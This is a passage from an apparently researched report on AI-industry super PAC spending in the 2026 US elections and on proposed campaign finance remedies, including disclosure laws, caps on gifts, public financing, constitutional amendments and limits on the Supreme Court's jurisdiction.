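Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger AI rules, tried to make the industry's support a liability. In October it announced $1.2 million of advertisements against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had backed: the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Flint lost. The group used a super PAC to attack the influence of super PACs, an approach O'Farrell rejected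 when Public First took it.

Technology workers may have influenced the donors more than voters did. Curi also reported that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after pressure from technology workers. This was probably a planned second gift, because the filings still include the first $25 million from him and his wife. If so, the network lost a gift equal to a third of what its super PACs raised.

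### Proposed remedies and their obstacles

Claypool's report recommends fuller disclosure, limits on super PACs and, eventually, a constitutional amendment. The DISCLOSE Act would make groups that spend on elections name their large donors. It would matter more for nonprofits such as Leading the Future's Build American AI and its rival Public First Action than for a16z's known gifts, which are already public. In the spring, The Nation counted over $321 million raised by 14 AI and crypto super PACs and noted that tens of millions more were going to groups that hide their donors.

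Opponents of the bill say people who give to unpopular causes need privacy to avoid harassment. An earlier version failed in the Senate in 2022 on a 49–49 vote. In the new Congress, the bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

A cap on gifts to super PACs would affect a16z far more. Under the $5,000 annual limit that applied to political committees before 2010, the founders could not have financed Leading the Future. The obstacle to a new cap is the appeals court ruling that removed that limit. Maine's voters approved a cap in 2024, according to a report listed by Fortune, but a federal judge blocked it in July 2025.

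Public financing would give candidates more money to respond to donors without limiting what those donors spend. A bill that the House passed in 2021 would have matched small gifts six to one, so that a $200 donation brought the candidate $1,400. At that rate, about 5,900 donors giving $200 each would have brought Bores as much as the $8.2 million spent against him. That bill also failed in the Senate. Even if Congress passed a similar bill, public funds could not automatically keep up with a super PAC, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that a state may not give a candidate extra public money in response to higher spending by an opponent or outside group.

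The most ambitious remedy is a constitutional amendment. In September 2025 four Democrats, including Senator Adam Schiff, proposed one that would let Congress and the states set reasonable limits on corporate political spending (Rep. Joe Neguse's office, *Neguse, Schiff, McGovern, and Lee Introduce Constitutional Amendment to Overturn Citizens United*, 2025). One of the four, Representative Jim McGovern, also reintroduced a broader version that would ban corporate political spending, cap what donors may give or spend, and stop paying members of Congress if they failed to create public financing (Free Speech For People, 2025).

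*Citizens United* is only part of the problem for reformers. *Wrong Case, Wrong Turn* (Citizen Lane, 2026) argues that most of the money depends on a much older case, *Buckley*, which protects individuals' independent spending. If the courts reversed only the 2010 rulings, Andreessen might lose the right to give $12.5 million to a super PAC, but he could still spend it on advertisements himself, though viewers would then see his name.

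An amendment that also reversed *Buckley* would give politicians power over almost all election spending, which is what defenders of free speech fear. ABA Journal's *Should First Amendment be revised to allow limits on campaign spending?* described an earlier Senate proposal of this kind, which had 43 co-sponsors and an exception for the press. Courts would have had to decide who counted as the press, including whether it covered a company like a16z, which publishes essays and podcasts about the laws it wants. In 2014 the proposal got 54 votes in the Senate, short of the 60 needed to end debate.

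The numbers needed for ratification are even harder to reach. Two-thirds of both chambers must approve an amendment, and 38 states must then ratify it (Hughes, 2026, *Letter to Congress*). The president has no veto. In the new Congress, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 32 Republican representatives. Any 13 states could then block the amendment by doing nothing. The idea is not unpopular, though. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia talked about an amendment more than any other policy, according to Citizen Lane, and won re-election by 18 points.

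On 4 December 2026, Representative Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed getting around those thresholds with an ordinary law that would take away the Supreme Court's authority over campaign spending cases, according to Common Dreams' *House Democrat Pitches New Plan to Scrap Citizens United* (2026). The Constitution lets Congress make exceptions to the kinds of appeals the court hears, but lawyers disagree about how far that power goes. The court's past decisions would still stand, and lower courts would normally keep following them unless the law somehow prevented that too. Trump could also veto the bill, since it would be ordinary legislation.
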